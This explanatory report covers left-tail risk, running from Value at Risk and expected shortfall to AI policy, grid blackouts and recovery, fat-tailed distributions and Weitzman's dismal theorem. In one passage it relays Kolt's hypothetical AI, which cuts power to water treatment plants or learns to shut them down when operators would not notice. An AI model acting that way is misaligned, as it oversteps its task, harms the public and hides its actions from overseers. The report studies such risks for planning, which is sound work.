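# Left-tail risk from advanced AI and infrastructure that is hard to restore

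## What left-tail risk means

Left-tail risk is the chance of rare, extremely bad outcomes. The name comes from probability graphs that place the worst outcomes on the left and the best on the right. Rare disasters sit at the far left, where the curve thins into a tail. Investors were the first to use the idea, for losses large enough to ruin a portfolio. Economists later applied it to climate change, and by 2022 researchers and policy writers were applying it to advanced AI. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) built on them.

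The AI disasters covered here include engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on essential services and the loss of human control over AI systems. This report also covers critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supply, because losing it would seriously harm a country's security, economy, health or safety, and repairs can take a long time. Utilities deal with brief power cuts every week, but cuts that last for months across a whole region are so rare that planners can learn little about them from past records.

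### Distributions and their tails

A probability distribution lists every possible outcome with its probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. For example, a power company's analysts might write down 1,000 equally likely versions of next year and sort them from the largest loss to the largest profit. Most versions fall near the middle, with an ordinary winter, a few storms and a modest profit. A few at the loss end include a ruinous lawsuit or the destruction of a major substation. A bar chart of how many versions fall at each level of profit would have a hump in the middle and a low, thin stretch, called a tail, at each end.

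The starting point of a tail is a convention. Many people in finance start it three standard deviations from the centre, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely results spread. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 99.7% of results fall within three standard deviations of the centre, leaving roughly 0.15% on each side. Others start the tail at two standard deviations or define it as a share of cases, such as the worst 1%. Market losses often have fatter tails than a normal distribution, meaning that extreme results are more common.

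The worst cases lie on the left only when the chart shows gains. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001), a paper on measuring financial risk, charts a portfolio's profit, so the worst results are the lowest values, which a minus sign then turns into positive losses. Insurers usually chart losses instead, which puts quiet years on the left and catastrophes on the right. When *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, warns of a heavy tail in the "loss distribution", it means the right tail. Similarly, extreme warming lies in the right tail of a chart of temperatures and in the left tail of a chart of human welfare. A reader who meets a "tail" in a technical paper should therefore first check what the axis measures.

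### Three ways to put a number on it

Expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In a medical example from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving incorrect advice and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. That figure is the average over many consultations, not the cost of any single one.

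Value at Risk measures only the bad end of the range of outcomes. The 99% Value at Risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds in no more than 1% of cases. Acerbi and Tasche describe this as the minimum loss in the worst 1% of cases. They find it odd that so many banks use the minimum, and suggest using the average loss in those cases instead, which is called the expected shortfall.

Suppose a government must choose between two options. Option A loses $1 billion every year. Option B loses nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $1,000 billion in the remaining one.

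| Measure, per year | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 99% Value at Risk | $1 billion | $0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | $1 billion | $100 billion |

The averages match because one-thousandth of $1,000 billion is $1 billion. B looks safer on Value at Risk because its disaster is rarer than one year in a hundred and so falls beyond the cut-off. Expected shortfall reverses the ranking. The worst 1% of 1,000 years is ten years, of which one costs $1,000 billion and nine cost nothing, for an average of $100 billion. If B's bad year cost twice as much, its expected shortfall would double but its Value at Risk would stay at zero. Acerbi and Tasche make the general criticism that Value at Risk marks where the worst cases begin without measuring how bad they get.

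The exact wording of the definition matters when losses come in one lump, as B's do. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, describes expected shortfall in its short summary *The market risk framework* (2019) as the average of all losses exceeding the Value at Risk. B's Value at Risk is zero and only one of its losses exceeds that, so this wording gives $1,000 billion. Acerbi and Tasche warn against another shortcut, which averages every result at or below the cut-off. B's cut-off is a result of zero, and all 1,000 years lie at or below it, so the average is $1 billion. Acerbi and Tasche's own definition always averages exactly the chosen share of cases, which gives the $100 billion. The result also depends on the share chosen. At 99.9%, the worst share of B contains only the disaster year, so the expected shortfall rises to $1,000 billion.

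Another defect of Value at Risk is that the figure for a group of risks can exceed the sum of their separate figures. If eleven independent projects each have B's odds, each has a 99% Value at Risk of zero. But the chance that at least one of them fails in a given year is about 1.09%, just above the 1% threshold, so the Value at Risk of the whole set is $1,000 billion. Expected shortfall never exceeds the sum of the separate figures. In this example, the separate figures add up to $1,100 billion and the combined figure is about $1,005 billion. Acerbi and Tasche treat this property, called sub-additivity, as essential to supervision. A regulator who has checked that each branch of a bank holds enough capital needs to know that the whole bank does too.

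Both measures assume the probabilities are known. If the chance of B's disaster were one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the 99% expected shortfall would be $10 billion. At one in 100, it would be $1,000 billion. If the chance could be anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the expected shortfall is uncertain by a factor of 100.

### From banking to climate to AI

Bank supervisors gave the phrase "tail risk" official standing. Under the old Basel rules, Value at Risk models largely determined how much capital a bank had to hold against trading losses. Losses in the 2008 financial crisis exposed the weakness of those rules. The Basel Committee issued a stop-gap in July 2009, began a full review in 2012, and published a new standard in January 2016. That standard (Basel Committee, 2016) moved from Value at Risk to expected shortfall to ensure "prudent capture of 'tail risk'". Acerbi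 and Tasche had made the mathematical case for expected shortfall fifteen years earlier.

Climate economists took up the idea soon after the crash. In February 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, analysed "low-probability, high-impact catastrophes" and argued that uncertainty about the basic workings of the climate fattens the tail of any forecast, even after researchers have learned from new data. He later drew the link to finance directly in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, writing that the 2008 crisis had taught people to stop thinking only in terms of thin-tailed curves such as the normal distribution. The idea did not transfer perfectly, because traders can estimate a tail from long price records, while nobody has a record of previous human-made warmings on this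 scale.

AI has even less of a record. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (June 2022) urged machine-learning researchers to prepare for "tail risks", arguing that the COVID-19 pandemic had shown the danger of ignoring rare, severe events. Later that month, a Foundation for American Innovation blog post, *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, made the same argument from the pandemic about guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then drafting. The post used the terms "low-probability, high-impact" and "catastrophic" and did not mention tails.

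NIST meant its framework to be voluntary, but the post argued that it would still have force because insurers and courts might expect AI developers to follow it as part of due care. If the framework left out catastrophic risks, companies would then learn to leave them out too. One possible source of such risks, according to the post, is AI systems that support decisions in energy, transport and healthcare, where a cyberattack or malfunction could cause massive damage or loss of life. This remains a clear early statement of the link between AI, rare disasters and infrastructure, but the evidence for it is thin. The post's examples of past failures are malfunctioning self-driving cars and harmful automatic playlists on YouTube. These show that AI systems are unreliable, but not how often that leads to catastrophe.

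The fullest legal treatment from that period is *Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law-review article that Noam Kolt wrote after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Kolt argues that AI companies have little reason to guard against "catastrophic tail events" because they race one another and do not themselves bear the harm that spreads across society. Kolt also argues that the regulatory proposals of the time dealt mainly with immediate harms and left gaps around general-purpose systems, misuse and damage to institutions. In one of the article's examples, an AI system with the goal of cutting energy use at water treatment plants might cut off their power altogether, or might learn to shut plants down when the operators would not notice.

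Kolt proposes a programme of "algorithmic preparedness". Regulators would try to anticipate large-scale harm, spread their effort over several uncorrelated strategies that they can scale up quickly, and keep testing new ones. They would also give more weight to worst-case outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. This last proposal goes further than the others, because Option B's expected loss already includes its worst case, weighted by its probability. A regulator who gives that case extra weight has decided to care about the tail beyond its contribution to expected loss.

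More recent work tries to describe the shape of the tail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies mathematically how small random fluctuations near a threshold can produce sudden jumps and, with them, heavy-tailed damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses lawsuits and other public records, and finds that incidents per unit of AI use seem to be falling while the largest single losses grow. Its examples run from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to a 2025 suit in which a Minnesota solar company blamed false statements in Google's AI search for lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A few lawsuits cannot establish the shape of a distribution, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* claims only that the losses "could become" heavy-tailed if nobody makes much effort to control them.

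### Who says "left-tail", and what officials write instead

The word "left" comes from finance, where investors worry more about ruin than about windfalls. Writers on AI mostly drop it. Kolt, Perrier and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* use "tail events" or "tail risks" to mean bad outcomes without specifying the side. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the term in a narrower, technical sense, for the probability that one particular model behaves catastrophically on inputs drawn from a specified range, with a second program judging what counts as catastrophic. A developer could in principle estimate that probability before releasing the model, but it would not measure how much damage the behaviour did in the world, which is what most policy writers want to know.

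Officials and companies tend to use words that describe severity. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, uses "catastrophic harms" for cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of control. In a regulatory filing quoted in the Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concedes that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Some laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, use the term "critical" risk or incident and define it by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage, as the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic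 AI risk?* (2026).

Terms such as "catastrophic risk" describe an event's severity regardless of its probability, so a legislator who regulates catastrophic risk need not show that the event is rare. Left-tail risk refers to events that are both severe and unlikely. The closest official equivalent is "low-probability, high-impact", which also specifies both.

### Terms that people confuse with it

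*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* defines an existential risk as one that could curtail humanity's long-term potential. An example is a loss of control over AI systems that ends in human extinction. A months-long blackout in one country would be a left-tail event but nowhere near an existential one. An existential risk also doesn't have to be improbable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster, sets out many scenarios and finds that more of them lead to doom than to abundance. Doom would be near the middle of the distribution if those scenarios were about equally likely, but counting them doesn't show how likely each one is.

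A risk is *systemic* when the harm spreads through connected institutions or damages the institutions themselves. Kolt's example is a flood of biased machine-written text that deepens political polarisation. Such harm could be slow and quite likely, in which case it would be a systemic risk but not a left-tail risk.

A *black swan*, a name popularised by the writer Nassim Taleb, is an event of extreme impact that people fail to foresee and then find easy to explain. Kolt's examples include the 2008 recession and COVID-19, though COVID-19 fits the label less well because governments had planned for pandemics for years. Kolt treats "black swans" and "catastrophic tail events" as the same thing. They overlap, but whether an event is a black swan depends on what people knew beforehand. Option B's disaster cannot be one, because its size and odds are part of the description.

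*Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, describes situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them. Engineers who connect a new kind of AI system to a power grid may be able to list the ways it could fail but have no failure record from which to estimate the odds. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) goes further, arguing that some AI technologies pose "deep uncertainties" in which neither the probability nor the impact is calculable, so the word "risk" gives a false impression of measurement. Left-tail risk and Knightian uncertainty often occur together. Weitzman's *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009), for example, describes the chance of a climate disaster as low but "not objectively knowable". A casino that accepts one enormous bet on a game with known odds, however,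 faces left-tail risk without Knightian uncertainty.

### Is a one-in-ten disaster still a tail risk?

Some estimates of AI risk are almost too high to count as tail risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts gave several kinds of catastrophic harm a probability above 10%, even with practical safeguards in place. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening in the period under study, it is too common for the usual cut-offs, because it fills the worst 1% of cases and another nine percentage points. Even Value at Risk, which missed option B's disaster, would register this one in full.

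Whether a danger counts as a tail risk depends on the period considered. A 10% chance spread evenly over a century comes to about 0.105% a year, or one year in 950, which is very nearly option B. Spread over a decade, it comes to about 1% a year. The same danger can therefore be a tail risk to a finance ministry that plans one budget at a time and an ordinary risk to someone thinking about a child's lifetime. Weitzman's climate disaster, warming of more than 6°C within a hundred years, had a probability of roughly 3% on the evidence then available. Weitzman called such disasters rare. Grist, an environmental magazine, replied that they probably are not that rare, which is a fair objection when the period is a century.

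People also disagree about whether a figure like 10% means anything. The Korea Times' editorial cites three large expert reviews to show that extinction scenarios are far from a consensus. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes seemingly precise estimates of catastrophe and calls for the pathway and assumptions behind each one. An average can mislead. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, their mean is 10%, which none of them believes. Nine of them consider the disaster a tail risk or close to it, while the tenth expects it to happen.

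The objection does not rule out high estimates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates likelihood from severity and points out that an unlikely but very severe event can worry people as much as a probable one. By that reasoning, people can take a danger seriously without calling it a "tail" risk. Someone who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe within a few years would do better to drop the word, which makes the danger sound remote, and could argue from expected value. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 billion is an expected loss of $100 billion, so any precaution that removed the danger for less than that would be worth its cost.

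## What makes an infrastructure loss hard to recover from

Option B's disaster was a single sum of money lost in one year. The loss of a power grid is harder to estimate because the harm keeps growing until engineers restore the supply. Two blackouts that start with the same number of homes in the dark can differ as much as a bad afternoon and a national disaster, and much of that difference depends on how long recovery takes.

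### What counts as critical

Congress passed the main US definition of critical infrastructure in 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section defines it as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. This covers both a substation that burns down and one that hackers switch off, although the first might take years to replace and the second might be running again by evening. The same section makes it US policy that any disruption should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable, and minimally detrimental", and a left-tail event meets few of these conditions apart from rarity.

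A 2022 European Union directive instead defines critical infrastructure by the service it supports. It includes any asset, facility, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an "essential service", meaning a service crucial to vital social functions, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. If a flood destroys one of a city's ten pumping stations and the other nine keep the taps running, the city has lost an asset but still has water. Recovery time follows the European approach and runs from the loss of a service until its acceptable restoration, whatever happens to the original equipment.

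The directive also requires governments to consider several factors when they judge how disruptive a failure would be, including the number of users, the area affected, the "degree and duration" of the impact, the dependence of other sectors and the availability of alternatives. Whether recovery is possible is not a separate factor.

Officials still argue about what counts as critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* names defining and identifying it as an area of "enduring concern". *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group ARI, recommends that the US president add AI itself to the list of critical sectors. It applies four tests proposed by the US cybersecurity agency CISA: the sector must be a coherent whole, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate, and official coordination must help. Only the second test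 concerns harm, so a sector could be vital to the country and still fail to qualify because existing rules were adequate.

### Depth, duration and reversibility

People may call an infrastructure loss catastrophic because most of the service is gone, because it will stay off for a long time, or because nobody can ever restore the earlier state. These properties can occur separately. Spain lost all the power on its mainland grid in April 2025 and had nearly all of it back by the next morning. After the blackout of August 2003, parts of Ontario had a modest but longer loss, with more than a week of rolling blackouts in which utilities cut off one district at a time to share a limited supply.

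Whether an infrastructure loss can be reversed depends on what people want back. Engineers can rebuild a burnt power station, and may even improve it, but they cannot bring back a patient who died when a ventilator lost power. An irreversible loss also removes choices that people might have wanted to make later, so its monetary cost may understate the harm.

### The resilience curve

Engineers combine depth and duration in a chart called a resilience curve. The vertical axis shows service as a share of normal and the horizontal axis shows time. The line runs flat at 100%, drops when the failure happens and climbs again as repairs proceed. The loss is the area between the normal line and the actual one:

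Loss = ∫ [N(t) − S(t)] dt

Here N is normal service, S is actual service, and the sum runs from the failure to full recovery.

The Spanish blackout, which began at 12:33, is a rough example. *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency medical services, reports that 55% of the national supply was back by 22:55. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reports restoring 99.95% of demand by 7:00 the next morning. If recovery was linear between those points, the area equals about 9.3 hours of total blackout, spread over more than 18 hours of partial recovery. Digital Substation, a trade site, puts Spain's lost load at 25,638 megawatts (MW), so the missing electricity would be roughly 240 gigawatt-hours if demand had stayed at that level.

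The end point of the recovery curve is also a matter of choice. Red Eléctrica had energised every substation on the transmission grid by 4:00, which gives a recovery time of about 15 and a half hours. Counting until 7:00 gives about 18 and a half. A household whose power returned after four hours would count a much shorter recovery.

A more serious weakness of the area is that it counts all lost hours alike. A 10% shortage lasting 93 hours has the same area as Spain's blackout. A utility could cover much of a 10% shortage by asking factories to stop work, and hospitals might be unaffected, but this doesn't help when the whole supply is lost. If service never returns, the area grows for as long as the analyst keeps counting, so the result depends more on the chosen cut-off date than on the damage.

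### Why a week can cost more than seven days

Most essential services have reserves that last through a short power cut. Water towers hold enough water to maintain pressure for a while, hospitals store diesel for their generators, and shops have food on the shelves. These reserves hide the damage on the first day and then run out at different times.

The following example uses invented prices for a medium-sized city without power for a week.

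| What fails | First day of failure | Harm per day | Days without it | Harm over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains electricity | Day 1 | $10 million | 7 | $70 million |
| Water pressure | Day 2 | $20 million | 6 | $120 million |
| Hospital backup power | Day 4 | $40 million | 4 | $160 million |
| Food and medicine stocks | Day 5 | $30 million | 3 | $90 million |
| **Total** | | | | **$440 million** |

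A one-day outage costs this city $10 million, and a week-long outage costs $440 million, 44 times as much. By the seventh day the city is losing $100 million a day, although the resilience curve for electricity has stayed at zero since the first minute.

Different prices would give a different ratio, but the week will cost more than seven times as much as the day whenever new failures begin after day one and the earlier ones continue at the same rate. In a real city, some harms also shrink because drivers learn to treat dark junctions with care, neighbours share cookers, factories make up lost production later, and fuel trucks arrive from outside. If help arrives before the reserves run out, a week-long outage may cost less than seven separate one-day outages. How long the reserves last compared with how long the repair takes therefore matters more than the length of the outage alone.

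### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity from outside before they can produce their own, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. After a total blackout, operators restart the grid from the few plants that can start without outside power, which is called a *black start*. Hydropower stations suit this well because falling water can turn a turbine with very little electricity.

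The operators energise a line from the first plant to another power station, then connect a few customers so that the generators have a steady load. Supply and demand must match at every step. If the operators connect too much demand at once, the small working section of the grid, called an island, collapses and they have to start again. Once several islands are stable, the operators synchronise and connect them.

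A country can restore power faster after a blackout if a neighbour's grid is still working. Ten minutes after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, Red Eléctrica energised its first substation, at Hernani, with power from France. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes how Spain began its recovery with help from France and Morocco and then added black starts, in which power plants restart without power from the grid. Portugal began with black starts at two power plants and later drew on its connections with Spain.

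Several of Spain's black starts failed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the official final report, lists Galicia, Cantabria and Andalucía among the regions that had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. Some plants assigned to black starts had trouble starting, and operators struggled to keep the islands stable while solar and wind plants they could not control fed power into them. The investigators recommended mandatory, realistic black-start tests every three years.

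Stockton (2025) suggests in *Surfing the Wave* that advanced batteries with the right electronics may eventually help restart the US grid and bring power back sooner to hospitals and military bases. Stockton adds that this equipment helps only if it survives the attack that caused the blackout.

### Transformers, specialists and services that need each other

A black start works only if the equipment is intact. Otherwise, recovery depends on factories making replacements. Large power transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again near the customer, are among the hardest parts to replace. The biggest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build them to order. In mid-2025 the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. *Securing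 the Modern Grid* (Culler, Stolworthy et al., 2025) warns that the US lacks domestic manufacturing capacity for extra-high-voltage transformers, so in an emergency it would have to compete for places in foreign factories' queues.

Operators can usually route power around one broken transformer, or install a spare if they have one, so a lead time of two and a half years for a new transformer does not necessarily mean a blackout that long. The lead time starts to determine the length of a blackout when an event destroys more transformers than operators can bypass or replace from stock.

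Skilled people are scarce in a similar way. Suppose a country has two crews, each able to rebuild a damaged substation in two weeks. They can repair two substations in two weeks, but twenty would take them twenty weeks, even if the damage to each is no worse. The same shortage could slow recovery from a cyberattack. Stockton points out that the companies that pool the output of rooftop solar panels and batteries typically have little or no cybersecurity expertise, so many of them would need outside help at the same time.

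Repairs also depend on services that the blackout may have stopped. Engineers need telephones to coordinate a restart, and telephone masts need power once their batteries are flat. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, and many power stations need water for cooling. Backup generators need diesel, which arrives in trucks that fill up at electric pumps. In Spain and Portugal, voice communications failed at local distribution companies and power plants, although the national operators' systems kept working. According to Power Magazine, this was one of the things that slowed the restoration. The investigators want grid operators and key power plants to have at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not rely on public networks.

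### Three grid failures compared

| | Northeast US and Ontario, August 2003 | Texas, February 2021 | Spain and Portugal, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without power | About 50 million | More than 4.5 million | More than 50 million |
| Demand cut off | 61,800 MW | About 20,000 MW at the peak | About 31,500 MW |
| Time to recover | Up to two days in the US; over a week of rolling blackouts in Ontario | Up to four days | Up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |
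| Uncontrolled collapse? | Yes | No, but close | Yes |

All three grids count as critical infrastructure under both definitions, but the events breach the US policy on disruptions in different ways. The Iberian blackout was brief but covered most of two countries. The worst of the Texas cuts fell within one state but lasted for days in freezing weather.

The figures for 2003 come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). CBC News' *INDEPTH* (2003) reported that investigators traced the cause to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The task force's final report groups the causes under inadequate understanding of the system, inadequate awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming, and inadequate diagnostic support from the bodies that oversee the regional grid. Tree trimming matters because power lines sag under heavy loads and can short-circuit against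 branches.

In February 2021, grid operators in Texas prevented a collapse by cutting off power to some customers. A joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that power plants had failed during a freeze because of frozen equipment and shortages of natural gas. Early on 15 February, the loss of these plants pulled the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, below 59.4. Many more plants would have disconnected automatically after nine minutes at that level, and the operators cut enough demand to bring the frequency back with less than five minutes to spare. Some of their cuts also switched off gas production sites, which left power stations shorter of fuel. ERCOT, the state's grid manager, said afterwards that a full collapse could have lasted weeks or months. There were reasons to take this estimate seriously. The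 inquiry found that many of the plants reserved for restarting the grid after a total blackout had broken down or lost output during the freeze, and Texas has only a few, limited links to other grids.

The Iberian grid failed too quickly for anyone to make such a choice. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) finds no single root cause and calls the blackout the first of its kind caused by excessive voltage. Earlier that day, operators had calmed two episodes of oscillation by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the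 voltage rose.

At 12:32:57 protective equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation. That pushed the voltage higher, and another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost at once by 928 MW across several provinces. In this cascading failure, each lost plant made the next loss more likely. Equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power was on standby, but staff had to switch it on by hand. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when supply falls short, worked as designed but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. The Spanish government's inquiry, reported in Naharnet's *Spain says April's blackout caused by multiple technical factors, not cyberattack*, ruled out an attack.

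The protective devices that spread the collapse probably also shortened the recovery. They disconnect equipment before high voltage can damage it, so most of the equipment that went offline that afternoon was still usable. If the same machines had been damaged, the first 90 seconds would have been similar, but recovery would have taken much longer.

Deaths do not track the number of people without power. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) compared deaths in Spain and Portugal with what their model predicted for a week without a blackout. They estimate 167 extra deaths in Spain by the end of the second day after the power failed, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Officials had confirmed seven. They find no clear excess in Portugal, and none in Spain over the full week. One explanation they offer for the full-week result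 is that some people who died were so frail that they would have died within days anyway. An earlier estimate by García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, was 147, with a range that included zero.

Texas cut off power to less than a tenth as many people, yet state health officials attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm, many of them from cold. The two counts use different methods, and the Texas figure includes deaths that the storm would have caused even without power cuts. Still, Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that their estimate for the Iberian blackout may be lower than those for some other blackouts because it happened in mild spring weather. They cite research linking the 2003 blackout to a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths and a rise of about 122% in accidental deaths.

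### Has any loss been permanent?

None of these three losses was permanent. Slower recoveries have been deadlier. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that all the storm's effects together caused 2,975 excess deaths on the island in about the first six months. Puerto Rico did get its electricity back, so even this loss of power was recoverable.

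Permanent losses are easier to find among single assets and places. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl permanently destroyed a reactor, and the nearby town of Pripyat is still abandoned. Ukraine nevertheless kept its electricity supply, and the last of the other reactors at the site ran until 2000. Part of Chernobyl therefore counts as an irrecoverable loss of critical infrastructure if the definition is based on assets, but not if it is based on services.

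Spain recovered from a complete power outage with help from France and Morocco, and Puerto Rico did so with crews and equipment from the US mainland. If a failure disabled the neighbours as well, or destroyed transformers in several countries at once, engineers would have to manage without that help. These two recoveries give little indication of how long that would take, and they do not show that a modern society can always restore its essential services.

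## Why averages mislead when losses are extreme

A planner could budget for outages using the average annual loss from thirty years of records. This works well when the probability of a loss falls quickly as its size increases. When the probability falls slowly, the long-run average depends mostly on events so rare that the records probably contain none of them.

### Thin tails and fat tails

In a thin tail, probability falls very quickly as outcomes become more extreme. Under a normal distribution, about one result in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the centre. Results beyond four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than that, and results beyond eight are another 50 billion times rarer. In a fat tail, doubling the distance from the centre might only halve the probability or cut it to a quarter, no matter how far out you start.

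*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) fits one curve of each kind to the same rough estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both curves give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C.

| Eventual warming of at least | Chance with a fat tail | Chance with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
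| 4.5°C | 1 in 7 | 1 in 7 |
| 6°C | 1 in 17 | 1 in 50 |
| 10°C | 1 in 70 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12°C | 1 in 125 | 1 in 3 billion |

Measurements from the middle of the range could hardly tell the two curves apart, yet at 10°C they differ by a factor of 20,000.

Statisticians don't agree on a definition of a fat tail. Weitzman's is broad enough to include the curve in this table, even though its average is still quite stable. Averages become unreliable when the tail is fatter than this curve's, because extreme events are then common enough to dominate the average.

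### The power law

The standard model of a fat tail is the power law, or Pareto distribution:

P(L > x) = (m/x)^a

Here L is the size of a loss, m is the smallest loss the formula covers, x is any larger amount and a is the tail exponent. One loss in 100 exceeds 10m if a is 2, and one in 10 does if a is 1.

The average loss is am/(a − 1) when the exponent a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. Lowering a from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the average from 3m to 11m, although it barely changes the formula for the smallest losses.

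We can see why by sorting the losses into bands, each starting at twice the size of the one before: m to 2m, 2m to 4m, 4m to 8m and so on. At a = 1.1, each band holds a little under half as many losses as the previous one, but those losses are twice as large. Each band adds about 93% as much to the average as the band before it, so bands far out in the tail still matter. At a = 1, every band adds the same amount, so the total never stops growing. Below 1, each band adds more than the last.

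The share of the average that comes from losses above x is (m/x)^(a − 1). At a = 1.1, losses above 1,000 times m account for about half of the average, although only about one loss in 2,000 is that large. If m is $1 million, the average loss is $11 million, and about half of that comes from losses above $1 billion. At a = 1.5, losses above 1,000 times m account for only about 3% of the average.

Expected shortfall has the same problem because it is also an average. When the mean loss is infinite, so is the expected shortfall.

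### Why a short record looks reassuring

Suppose a utility has recorded 100 losses that follow a power law with a = 1.1. There is a 95% chance that none of them exceeds 1,000m. The mean loss in records without one that large is about 5.5m, half the true mean. Half of all 100-loss records contain no loss above about 92m, and the mean loss in those records is only 4m. The utility would need to record about 1,400 losses to have an even chance of seeing one above 1,000m.

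A few records give an average that is too high. One loss of 10,000m adds 100m to the average of a 100-loss record, which is far too much. The overestimates and underestimates cancel out across all possible records, but a planner has only one record, and its average will probably be too low.

The largest loss on record is also a poor guide to the largest possible loss. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI what Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. With a tail exponent of a = 1.1, a record-breaking loss has a 47% chance of being more than double the old record and an 8% chance of being more than ten times it. However, the paper's model of AI losses assumes a finite average and a well-behaved moment-generating function, and fat-tailed distributions lack such a function under Weitzman's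 2009 definition. The model can include disasters that have never happened, but it excludes tails so fat that such disasters would dominate the average.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far the planner has known the shape of the tail. The "dismal theorem" in Weitzman's 2009 paper on climate catastrophe covers the case where people have to estimate it.

The argument starts with how much people will consume in the future, after climate damage, as a share of what they consume now. Suppose the logarithm of that share follows a normal distribution. If economists knew the distribution's spread, its tail would be thin and they could use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

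People have to estimate the spread of a normal curve from a limited number of observations, and the true spread could be larger than it looks. A somewhat larger spread makes little difference near the centre but makes extreme outcomes far more likely. Averaging over all the plausible spreads produces a Student-t distribution, which looks almost normal in the middle but has a power-law tail. More data makes this tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the normal curve's.

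Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. If risk aversion is 2, the value Weitzman uses, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. At 1% of today's consumption, an extra unit would be worth 10,000 times what it is worth now.

In Weitzman's model, the probability of outcomes falls like a power law as they get worse, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. The rise in value eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so there is no upper limit to what people today should give up to secure one more unit of consumption for the future.

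Nobody can act on an infinite answer, so Weitzman sets a floor below which consumption cannot fall. The floor depends on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If civilisation is valued at 100 times annual consumption per person, which is roughly the value of a single human life, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If it is valued at 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%, and an extra unit of consumption there counts a million times as much as it does today. A one-in-a-million chance of falling to that floor then counts as much in the calculation as the certainty of staying at today's level. Under Weitzman's theorem, for any finite amount of evidence, the answer grows without limit as the value placed on civilisation rises.

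Weitzman exempts fat-tailed risks from this if they threaten only a small part of a society's assets, because the rest limits the harm. The bankruptcy of one power company would be exempt, but climate change is not, because it could affect everything at once.

### Nordhaus's objections

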